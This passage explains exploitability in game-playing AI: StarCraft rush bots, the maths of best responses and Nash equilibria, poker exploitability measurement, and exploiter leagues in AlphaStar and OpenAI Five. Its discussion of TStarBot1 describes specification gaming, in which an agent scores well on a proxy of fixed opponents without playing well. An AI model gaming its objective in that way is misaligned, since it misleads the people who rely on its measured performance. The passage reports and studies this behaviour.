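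Sun and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the training opponents were too much alike. The built-in programs have several strategies, but far fewer than people do, and an agent gains nothing from preparing for attacks it never meets. The other is that the agent did not explore deeply enough. A zergling requires one building, while the advanced units require a chain of buildings in the right order. An agent that tries actions at random will discover zerglings very early and may never complete the longer chains. If the rush already wins most games, the agent also has little to gain from looking further.

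The two causes need different remedies. More varied opponents would punish the rush, but the agent would still have to find a better strategy. Sun and colleagues left both problems to later work, for which they proposed using self-play and more randomness. DeepMind went further with AlphaStar, training it against agents that were trained only to find its weaknesses.

Fixed opponents are still common in tests. MicroRTS is a simple strategy game played on a grid. Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues (2018) explain in *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* that its contest lets researchers study the genre's problems without the engineering a commercial game requires. In 2026 the *MicroRTS LLM Competition* used the game to test language models against six fixed opponents. Three of these are scripts that rush, each with a different type of unit. The smaller of the two maps is 8 by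 8 squares, so attackers never have far to travel.

In this contest, a player that can't stop a rush will do badly whatever its other skills, and one that can will already beat half its opponents. That may be reasonable, since a player that loses to the simplest attack isn't playing well. But the total score doesn't distinguish a model that plans well from one that has just learned to keep its soldiers at home for the first few minutes. Results for each opponent would help to tell them apart.

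### Whether a rush is a form of gaming

StarCraft players have long argued about rushes, or early attacks. Many call the more devious ones "cheese", and players who disliked rushes used to put "no rush 20 minutes" in the names of their online games. They had to agree on this rule among themselves because the game itself allows early attacks.

Contest organisers have made a similar distinction. The AIIDE rules treated some things as cheating, such as sliding buildings across the ground or walking soldiers over walls, but did not forbid rushes. The game's developers never intended buildings or soldiers to move in these ways, and a program can make them do so by sending commands that a human player can't. A four-drone rush uses only ordinary moves, and anyone can prepare for it.

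On this view, ZZZKBot's opponents were at fault. The aim of a match is to destroy the other side, and ZZZKBot did so as quickly as the game allows. The AIIDE call for entries lists scripting among the techniques the contest is meant to exhibit. Rushes have also been good for the field. Čertický and colleagues note that bots have moved from one-attack strategies towards a more standard style with plans for the middle and end of the game, and developers had to deal with rushes to make that change.

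The main objection to the rush concerns what people conclude from the results. Contests like these are supposed to measure progress in AI for a complicated game that involves scouting, planning and long-term choices, but a bot that wins in three minutes hardly needs any of these. When most of its opponents lack the same defence, thousands of games repeat essentially the same test. The win rate is accurate, but it measures how many entrants were unprepared for an early zergling attack.

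In the 2016 Student StarCraft AI Tournament, Rooijackers's bot LetaBot beat Iron and krasi0, two of the strongest entrants, by attacking with its workers at the very start of the game. Rooijackers chose this attack because he knew the two bots couldn't handle it. He said he had no regrets, but he promised their developers not to do it again.

The rush can also beat human players. In 2017 the CIG organisers had three people each play a single game against ZZZKBot, which uses a scripted four-drone rush. The professional won, but the novice and the middle-level player both lost.

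Whether the rush counts as specification gaming depends, as with the tic-tac-toe program, on why someone chose those opponents. Coxe wanted to win a contest against the bots that entered, and he did, so his rush was opponent exploitation but not specification gaming. Sun and colleagues wanted an agent that plays StarCraft II well, and they used the built-in opponents as a proxy for that. An agent that scores 81% against the hardest of them but loses to anyone who has noticed its habit does well on the proxy without playing well, so TStarBot1's rush is both opponent exploitation and specification gaming.

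One can sometimes measure how much a win depended on opponents lacking a defence. UAlbertaBot won the AIIDE contest in 2013 by almost ten percentage points. The organisers entered the identical program again in 2014, after its rivals had prepared for early attacks, and it came seventh. A few months later, a slightly adjusted version took third place in the Student StarCraft AI Tournament against a different field.

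## How exploitability is defined and measured

Exploitability, a measure from game theory, is the amount a player loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it. Unlike contest results such as UAlbertaBot's, it does not depend on who else enters.

### Rush, economy and defence

In an invented strategy game, each player secretly chooses one of three plans: an early rush, a greedy economy, or a solid defence. A plan's payoff is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. The rush wins 80% of games against economy and loses 20%, so its payoff is 0.6. Economy has a payoff of 0.4 against defence, and defence has a payoff of 0.5 against the rush. The table gives the payoff to the player named on the left.

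| | Against rush | Against economy | Against defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Economy | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Defence | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses. The plans form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) reports that researchers have observed cycles in StarCraft II, Age of Empires II and Dota 2.

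A player who always picks the same plan has a pure strategy. One who picks at random with fixed probabilities has a mixed strategy. Suppose the opponent plays rush, economy and defence with probabilities $r$, $e$ and $d$. The three plans then earn, on average:

- rush: $0.6e - 0.5d$
- economy: $0.4d - 0.6r$
- defence: $0.5r - 0.4e$

The opponent is safe if none of these is positive. Setting all three to zero gives $d = 1.2e$ and $r = 0.8e$. The probabilities add up to 1, so $3e = 1$, and the safe mixture is 4/15 rush, 1/3 economy and 2/5 defence. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The rush has the largest payoff in the table but the smallest share of the mixture, because a player who rushed more often would make defence profitable for the other side.

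### The formula

The best response to a strategy is whatever does best against it. In a symmetric game, where both sides have the same options and equilibrium play earns zero, the exploitability of a strategy $\pi$ is the best response's expected payoff:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi)$$

Here $u(\pi', \pi)$ is what $\pi'$ earns on average against $\pi$. We only need to check pure strategies, because a mixture earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn. A bot that always plays economy has exploitability 0.6, because rush earns 0.6 against it. Against an even mixture of the three strategies, rush earns (0.6 − 0.5)/3 and defence earns (0.5 − 0.4)/3, both about 0.03, while economy loses. The even mixture therefore has exploitability of about 0.03, and the equilibrium has exploitability zero.

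Many games favour one seat. If $v_i$ is what player $i$ gets when both sides play an equilibrium, the exploitability of a strategy $\sigma_i$ is the shortfall from that value against a best response $b(\sigma_i)$:

$$\varepsilon_i(\sigma_i) = v_i - u_i(\sigma_i, b(\sigma_i))$$

In a large game nobody may know $v_i$. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, get round this by letting the players swap seats after each game. The two values add up to zero, so they cancel, and the exploitability of a program that plays $\sigma_1$ in one seat and $\sigma_2$ in the other is

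$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = \frac{u_2(\sigma_1, b_2(\sigma_1)) + u_1(b_1(\sigma_2), \sigma_2)}{2}$$

Exploitability is the average of what a best response wins from each of the two seats. Some papers leave out the division by two and call the total NashConv, so their figures are twice as large.

### Why a ranking can put an exploitable player first

Suppose ten bots enter a tournament for the invented game and each plays all the others equally often. One always rushes, seven always play economy, one always defends, and one plays the equilibrium mixture. The rush bot earns (7 × 0.6 − 0.5 + 0)/9 ≈ 0.41 per game, a win rate of about 71%, and finishes first despite an exploitability of 0.5. The equilibrium bot has zero exploitability but finishes second, with a win rate of 50%.

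If the organisers replace six of the economy bots with defence bots, the rush bot's win rate falls to 34% and it finishes last. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes this weakness of average scores, which change when somebody enters more copies of an existing strategy.

The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player a rating $r$ and predicts the chance that A beats B from the difference. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) writes the prediction as

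$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Elo ratings fitted to the first tournament also put the rush bot on top. They predict that it will beat the defence bot in 78% of their games, but it wins only 25%. Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle, because giving each player a single number always ranks the players in order.

Nash averaging, a method from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), prevents copies of a bot from affecting the ratings. It treats the tournament table as a game, finds an equilibrium, and rates each bot by its payoff against that equilibrium. In the invented tournament, all ten bots get a rating of zero. Equal ratings are fair to the bots that beat each other in a cycle. But the rush bot also gets the same rating as the equilibrium bot, so a developer who wants a safe player still has to measure exploitability separately.

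A bot that beats every known opponent can still be exploitable. Suppose a developer tests the rush bot against a hundred opponents that play economy at least half the time and defence otherwise. It beats every one of them by at least 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, yet it would lose by 0.5 to a bot that always defends. A bot's largest loss in a set of tests is only a lower bound on its exploitability. If it never lost, that bound is zero, which holds for every bot. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns for this reason that fixed test opponents can reward brittle agents.

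In the invented game, three tests would be enough, one for each pure strategy. Real games have far too many pure strategies to test one by one. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that even Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards, has more than 10<sup>86</sup>. A program can still find the best response without listing them all, by working backwards from the end of the game. At each decision, it calculates how likely each hidden card is, given how the fixed opponent plays, and keeps the action that earns most.

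### Limit poker, where researchers can compute it

Heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, has about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> states. Visiting each state once would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues found a way to share calculations between states that look the same to an outside observer, and treated suits as interchangeable where that made no difference. This cut the time to 76 days on one processor, or about a day on 72 processors.

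The method was used on programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). A program that folds every hand has an exploitability of 750.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
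| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper won the competition's knockout event although it was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean. PULPO, which had an exploitability of 399, won the other event, which ranked programs by total winnings. Its designers had accepted higher exploitability in return for larger wins against weak opponents.

The same experiments also showed that exploitability in a simplified game can be a poor proxy for exploitability in the full game. The full game was too large to solve at the time, so developers solved a version that treated similar hands as identical. As the solving program ran longer, its strategy kept getting less exploitable in the simplified game. In the full game, its exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Nobody could have noticed the rise before it was possible to calculate exploitability in the full game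 exactly.

By 2015, Bowling and colleagues had reduced exploitability in the full game to 0.986 thousandths of a big blind. Their program played against itself and kept a running total, for each action at every decision, of how much better that action would have done than its actual play. It then chose among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. This took 1,579 rounds over 68 days and 900 years of processor time.

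They call the game "essentially" solved, and they give the word a precise meaning. Imagine a person who knows the best response and plays it without error for 70 years, 12 hours a day and 200 hands an hour, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. To be 95% sure of coming out ahead after all those hands, the person needs an average advantage of at least

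$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00105$$

big blinds per hand. The solution gives away slightly less than that. The calculation also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind, which is why the general formula has to allow for unequal seats.

### Larger games and lower bounds

In no-limit poker, players choose how much to bet, and the competition's version has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, too many for anyone to compute an exact best response. But any opponent a tester constructs can win, on average, at most as much as the best response would, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. A large win proves that the tested program is weak, while a small win or a loss may only mean that the tester searched badly.

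Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built such an opponent and called it local best response. It has access to the tested bot's strategy but not to its cards. At the start of a hand, it treats all the bot's possible cards as equally likely. After each of the bot's actions, it updates these probabilities based on how often the bot would take that action with each possible set of cards. It then picks the bet that would earn the most if either the bot folded at once or both players checked and called until the end of the hand.

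The local best response method looks only one action ahead, but it won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from each of four competition poker bots, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. The bots would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Matches among the top three bots that year were all decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition, but of the four bots it lost the least to local best response.

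The size of the bound depends heavily on how the tester plays. Local best response won 574 from one of the bots when it could bet from the first round, but 4,675 when it had to wait until the third of the four betting rounds. Its early bets had made the bot fold before there was much money in the pot.

The bound was useless in another case, when Lisý and Bowling tested a bot that distinguished every hand but had a strategy for very few bet sizes. Restricted to those sizes, local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although an exact best response with the same restriction would have won 90. When local best response could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403. The first result alone might have led a tester to call the bot nearly unbeatable.

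Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced this rule with learning so the method works for other games. A player whose policy is fixed becomes part of the environment, so an ordinary learning program can train against it. They combined this training with a search through future moves.

In Leduc hold'em, the learned opponent found 86% of the exact exploitability of a player that acts at random. In a version of no-limit poker with four betting options, it found 99% for the random player, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a player that always calls, local best response found 99% and the learned opponent found 69%. Local best response assumes that the rest of a hand will be played by calling, which is exactly what this player does. Each figure is a valid lower bound, so a tester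 who can run both methods can keep the higher one.

Learning to exploit a target can be difficult when the target is strong. Timbers and colleagues trained a learner against versions of a chess program saved at different stages of its development. It learned to beat an early version but none of the later ones. They suspect that it never won a game by chance against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from, like the StarCraft II agents that never earned their reward for winning. It is unclear whether the later versions were hard to exploit or the exploits were just hard to find.

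*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained best responses to a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. These opponents earned about 1.0 units a round against an early version of the program and about 0.25 against versions trained for longer. This is good evidence that the program improved against opponents found with that much training, but an opponent that could earn more may still exist.

Exact measures of exploitability are better where they are feasible. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that compute exploitability in under two minutes for five games, each with millions of decision points. They then compared learning methods over 7,000 training runs and found that specialised methods for games with hidden information did no better than simpler general ones.

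Even an exact exploitability figure can mislead in games without chance or hidden information. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also reporting how much training it takes to find the winning line. A best response starts with full knowledge of its opponent's strategy, but a real rival has to discover the weakness. A later section describes amateur-level tricks that beat superhuman Go programs.

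### The price of safety

The equilibrium mixture in the invented game averages zero against every opponent, including the bot that always plays economy, against which a rush would earn 0.6. Equilibrium players usually do better in real games, because opponents also make mistakes that hurt them against anyone. Even then, an equilibrium player can miss most of the available profit.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured exploitability in limit hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. Their near-equilibrium program won 93 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a weak bot called A60, while a strategy computed to beat A60 won 2,170 thousandths. That strategy lost to all seven other programs in the test, by between 305 and 701 thousandths, so it was risky to use against other opponents.

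An equilibrium opponent may also be dull to play against. In the invented game, a person facing one wins half the games whichever plan they choose, even if they rush every time. A designer who wants players to learn from their mistakes needs an opponent that detects and exploits their habits.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling's method lets a designer choose how much safety to give up. The designer starts with a model of the opponent and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. The program then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as it can. At $p = 0$ the resulting strategy is an equilibrium, and at $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model.

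In the invented game, suppose the model is a bot that always plays economy and $p$ is 0.5. A response that gains $g$ from this bot and has exploitability $\varepsilon$ then earns $0.5g - 0.5\varepsilon$. The table compares four responses.

| Response | Gain from the economy bot | Exploitability | Payoff at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rush 40% of the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
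| 2/3 rush, 1/3 economy | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Always rush | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The method rushes in two-thirds of games and plays economy in the other third. The economy games gain nothing against the economy bot, but they beat the defence that counters rushing. For the same risk, this response gains much more than switching at random between the rush and the equilibrium. When $p$ is below 1/3, the method plays the equilibrium, and when $p$ is above 3/5, it always rushes.

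In poker, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified game they used for the calculation. The response to A60 won 582 thousandths of a big blind per hand against A60, six times as much as the near-equilibrium program did. Averaged over all eight opponents, the response won 78 and the near-equilibrium program won 56, while the strategy aimed only at A60 lost 142.

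In *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2021) treated bots from the 2015 AIIDE StarCraft contest as the strategies a player could choose from. They found that departing from equilibrium was useful against opponents that chose poorly among them.

A program that meets an unknown opponent must model that opponent during play, and the model may be wrong. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) compute the exploitability of each restricted response before playing it and reject any that exceeds a fixed budget. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc hold'em, their program gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand against 24 opponents by the end of a match. A program that used the same models but played a full best response half the time gained 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

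In another test, the opponent first played badly on purpose, then switched to punishing the response. It won 1.25 chips per hand from a version without a budget and 0.009 from the version with one.

The budget doesn't help the program learn faster. Its average gain was less than a fifth of the 1.169 chips available to a player who knew each opponent's strategy from the start, and after 800 hands it was profiting from only 13 of the 24 opponents. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about a thousand observations to confirm that the frequency of an opponent's action has risen from 10% to 28%. In the 2017 AIIDE contest, each pair of bots played 110 games.

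## Training opponents against agents that look for their weaknesses

A best response shows where a program is weak, and the program can then practise against it until it stops losing. DeepMind based the training of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, on this idea. In 2019, AlphaStar reached the highest league of human players.

### Why self-play can run in circles

The simplest kind of self-play trains each version of a program to beat the version before it. In the invented game from the previous section, rush beats economy, economy beats defence and defence beats rush. If version 1 always plays economy, version 2 will rush, version 3 will defend and version 4 will play economy again. A developer who compares each version only with its predecessor will see 300 improvements in a row, but version 301 is identical to version 1 and still loses to a rush.

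Fictitious play, a method from 1951, avoids this by computing a best response to an even mixture of all earlier strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. In the invented game, if the first choice is economy and ties go to the most recently chosen plan, the first 100 choices are 29 rushes, 27 economies and 44 defences. A player who picks at random from these 100 choices has an exploitability of 0.037, which falls to 0.017 after 500 choices.

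Only the mixture is safe, because the newest strategy is always a single plan that another plan beats. The developer therefore has to keep the old strategies and choose among them at random. The method is also slow in complex games. Computing 500 best responses takes almost no time in a game with three plans, but in StarCraft a single one can take days of training.

### Policy-space response oracles

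Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general loop called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An "oracle" here is whatever procedure produces a best response. The loop works as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as one that acts at random.
2. Let the policies play one another and record the average results in a table.
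3. Treat the table as a small game and compute a mixture of the policies for each player.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture, until it is roughly a best response.
5. Add the new policy to the collection and go back to step 2.

If step 3 computes a Nash equilibrium, the collection needs only three policies for the invented game. It starts with economy, and the best response is to rush. Since rushing beats economy, the equilibrium of these two policies is to rush every time, and the best response to that is defence. With all three policies in the table, step 3 finds the equilibrium of the whole game. No further policy can gain anything against that equilibrium, so the developer can stop.

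Other rules for step 3 turn the loop into older methods. Putting all the weight on the latest policy makes the loop cycle through strategies, and equal weights give fictitious play. With exact best responses, the equilibrium rule always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player game, though it may have to try every strategy first. This guarantee doesn't hold with learned responses, because the loop also appears finished when step 4 misses a weakness.

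Another drawback of equilibrium weights is that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents never sees the situations those opponents avoid, so it may play badly in them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the collection at least a small chance of being the opponent.

### How AlphaStar learned from human games

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe a similar process for AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Self-play alone is very unlikely to discover new strategies in a game this complex, so they first trained a neural network to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. After this training, the network already ranked above 84% of human players.

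Reinforcement learning then improved on the imitator by rewarding agents for the result of each match. Training also penalized agents when their choices differed from the imitator's. In some games, the main agents received extra reward for following the strategy of a randomly chosen human player, including the first 20 buildings and units. Without such help, an agent that has learned to fight on the ground is very unlikely to discover air units, because its first clumsy attempts to build them make it lose more often.

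In a smaller experiment with one faction and one map, an agent trained without any human data reached an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" bot. The imitator alone reached 936, and an agent that used human data in all these ways reached 1,540.

### The league

AlphaStar's league had 12 learning agents. Each of StarCraft's three factions had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time, the training software saved a frozen copy of an agent, called a player, for others to practise against. By the end there were almost 900 players.

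| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Current main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), players it has trouble with (15%) | Current main agents | All saved players |
| When the software saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After it beats every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
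| Return to the imitator | Never | After every copy | After one copy in four, on average |

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so it can use a trick that would fail against most opponents. Suppose it wins 75% of its games with a cannon rush. The software saves a copy, and the main agents start meeting this rush in training, lose to it, and learn to kill the worker that builds the cannons. Meanwhile, the software resets the exploiter to a version that imitates people, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness than to refine the same rush. If it wins fewer than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it also practises against older copies of about its own strength.

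League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. No agent trains specifically to exploit them, so they can have serious weaknesses.

AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in its defensive wall of buildings. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Oriol Vinyals credits this habit especially to the exploiters.

### Choosing harder opponents more often

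With 900 saved players, an agent that beats 899 of them and always loses to the last one has an average win rate of 99.9%. If it drew opponents evenly, it would meet the one that matters once in 900 games. AlphaStar's league therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play, in which agent $A$ meets saved player $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

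The sum runs over all candidate opponents $C$. The usual weighting is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. An opponent that the agent always beats gets zero weight.

If an agent beats three saved players in 95%, 70% and 30% of games, and $p$ is 2, the weights are 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.49. The agent therefore plays the hardest opponent 84% of the time, the middle one 15% and the easiest less than 1%. Beaten opponents stay in the pool, so if the agent later forgets how to beat one, it plays that opponent more often again.

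A weak agent may learn nothing from opponents that beat it every time. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league used $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which is largest when the agent wins half its games. In the example, the players it beats 70% and 30% of the time would each get 45% of the games.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each part in the smaller experiment. They first compared ways of choosing opponents, without any exploiters. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

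| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that had forgotten how to beat some of its earlier versions. Fictitious play prevented this, but the agent learned much more slowly. Combining the two methods kept the advantages of both.

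Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. In a separate comparison of whole leagues, each using its best mixture of players, the league scored 6% with main agents only, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

The gain in rating may be somewhat inflated. Of the 57 opponents used for these ratings, 40 came from early in a full league with exploiters, so agents trained in such a league had practised against similar players. The other 17 trained without exploiters and followed strategies that the researchers picked by hand, including a cannon rush. In the full-scale league, the main agents also improved steadily against these 17.

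Matches between the saved players also suggest that the main agents did not keep returning to old strategies. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

### AlphaStar against people

The league trained for 44 days, and each of its 12 agents used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips and about 4,200 processor cores. AlphaStar then played on Blizzard's online ladder, with limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could see at once. The final version won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Its ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players.

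These opponents had little chance to look for a weakness, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts. An earlier round of testing was cut short because the anonymity broke down after 50 games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder does not directly measure how well AlphaStar resists exploitation by people who play it repeatedly. Repeated play matters a great deal for some programs, such as Tencent's TStarBot1, which kept losing once a person noticed that it tended to rush.

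There is little evidence from people who knew they were playing an AI. In December 2018 an earlier version beat two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 each. It played only one faction on one map, did not have to move a camera to see what was happening, and could act faster than the final version. DeepMind then built a prototype that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a follow-up game. One game isn't enough to tell whether he had found a weakness he could exploit again or the prototype was just weaker than the earlier version.

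Wünsch also helped DeepMind test the final version. He noticed that when he did several things at once, AlphaStar didn't always detect all of them. He counted this in its favour because people have the same trouble, but an opponent could also exploit it.

The main exploiters did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents became more robust. The decline is some evidence for this, but an exploiter may also do worse because a weakness has become harder to find. Each exploiter trained for at most 4 billion steps before it started again. It also began by copying human play and was penalized for departing from it, so it was probably unlikely to find strategies that no person would try.

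The league therefore shows that the main agents could resist the exploiters trained against them, within the time those exploiters had. Someone with a frozen copy of the program could search for longer or try stranger strategies, as researchers later did with the Go program KataGo.

### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

OpenAI trained its programs for Dota 2 without exploiters. In Dota 2, two teams of five each defend a base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, while computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base. Some tournaments also include a one-on-one version.

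OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a one-on-one bot trained by self-play. In August 2017 it beat the top professional Arteezy 10–0. It also beat Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let people at a tournament try to beat it by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. Their successful tricks fell into three groups:

- A player lured the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared. Dozens of them ended up chasing the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
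- A player bought two items that made the hero much faster than the bot's at the start, killed the bot early, and used the head start to kill it again.
- Very skilled players hit the bot with three to five spells in quick succession before either side had grown stronger.

A professional player called Pajkatt had already won a game against OpenAI's bot by buying a magic wand, which restores health, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added the wand to the purchases allowed in training.

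Two days later, OpenAI's staff saw the latest bot throw away much of its health at the start of each game, and at first mistook this for a fault. The bot was baiting the other copies, which attacked too eagerly when it looked weak. Much as in the invented game, it had found a trick that worked against its training partners. After more self-play, the copies learned to counter the bait.

### OpenAI Five

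OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. Each past version $i$ had a score $q_i$, and the program chose it with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. When the current version beat it, the score changed to

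$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions. After a loss the score stayed the same. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that the program rarely picks some versions, so each score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current version wins. Versions that always lose soon drop out of training, as in AlphaStar's league.

OpenAI also varied the training games so that the agents would meet more situations. The software randomised the choice of heroes, their starting strength and gold, and the items they bought, which gave the agents practice against unusual purchases like Pajkatt's wand. It also gave a powerful monster a random amount of health, because agents that had only met it at full strength learned to stay away. Berner and colleagues separately tested assigning heroes to particular parts of the map. This had seemed necessary to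 keep all five from moving around together, but it helped little.

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for one day). In April 2019 it beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, 2–0. The games used only 17 of the 117 heroes and left out a few items.

OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days. People played 7,257 games and won 42 (0.6%). OpenAI counted the 3,140 abandoned games as wins for its program. Without them, people won 1.0% of the games. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, quoted by PCGamesInsider.biz, said the players had catalogued every weakness but found no exploit that was easy to carry out.

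This was a better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's, because players knew who their opponent was and could share what they learned. The 42 wins came from 29 teams, so some teams won more than once. Those teams may have found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly, or they may just have been very good.

Four days of public play is still a short search for weaknesses. OpenAI later trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the software. It used about a fifth as much computation and won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least about 0.96. OpenAI did not train Rerun to find OpenAI Five's weaknesses, so Rerun was probably just better at the game. But its result shows that a program can be far from unbeatable even when the public wins only one game in a hundred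 against it.

### Smaller leagues

Few developers have enough hardware to train a league like AlphaStar's. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild it with less. Each round of exploiter training took more than ten days when it ran for as many steps as DeepMind had used. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to keep up with the main agent, and the gap grew as training went on.

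A game studio has even less time, because the game itself can change every day. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, made exploiters learn faster by letting them use the main agent's own estimates of how well it is doing. An exploiter normally learns only at the end of a game whether its moves were good. But the main agent has a function $Q$ that estimates its future reward for every action, and since it is frozen, the exploiter's training program can consult it after every move. The exploiter's reward becomes

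$$R'(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward and $\alpha$ is a small number, 0.01 in the largest test. The last term disappears when the game ends. A move gets a higher reward if it leaves the main agent in a position that the main agent rates as poor.

The extra term looks like half of a potential-based shaping reward because it lacks the part that cancels the value of the previous state. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore change which policy is best. They shift the term so that it is never positive, to keep the exploiter from collecting reward by repeating a cycle of states. They also use it only for exploiters, which leaves the main agent's goal unchanged.

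The main agent's estimates can also be wrong, especially where it has a weakness. In Connect 4, an agent that learned only from its opponent's estimates failed. An agent that learned from the real result, with those estimates as a small addition, learned faster than one that didn't use them.

The largest test was a league for For Honor, a sword-fighting game from Ubisoft, with one computer running the game and two graphics processors for training. An exploiter was finished when it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. With the new reward, the league produced 11 finished exploiters in 24 hours in each of three runs. Rewarding exploiters for hitting the opponent, or penalising them for being hit, produced at most nine, and rewarding them only for the result produced fewer. In a run of about 100 hours, the new reward produced 16 finished exploiters, compared with 13 without it.

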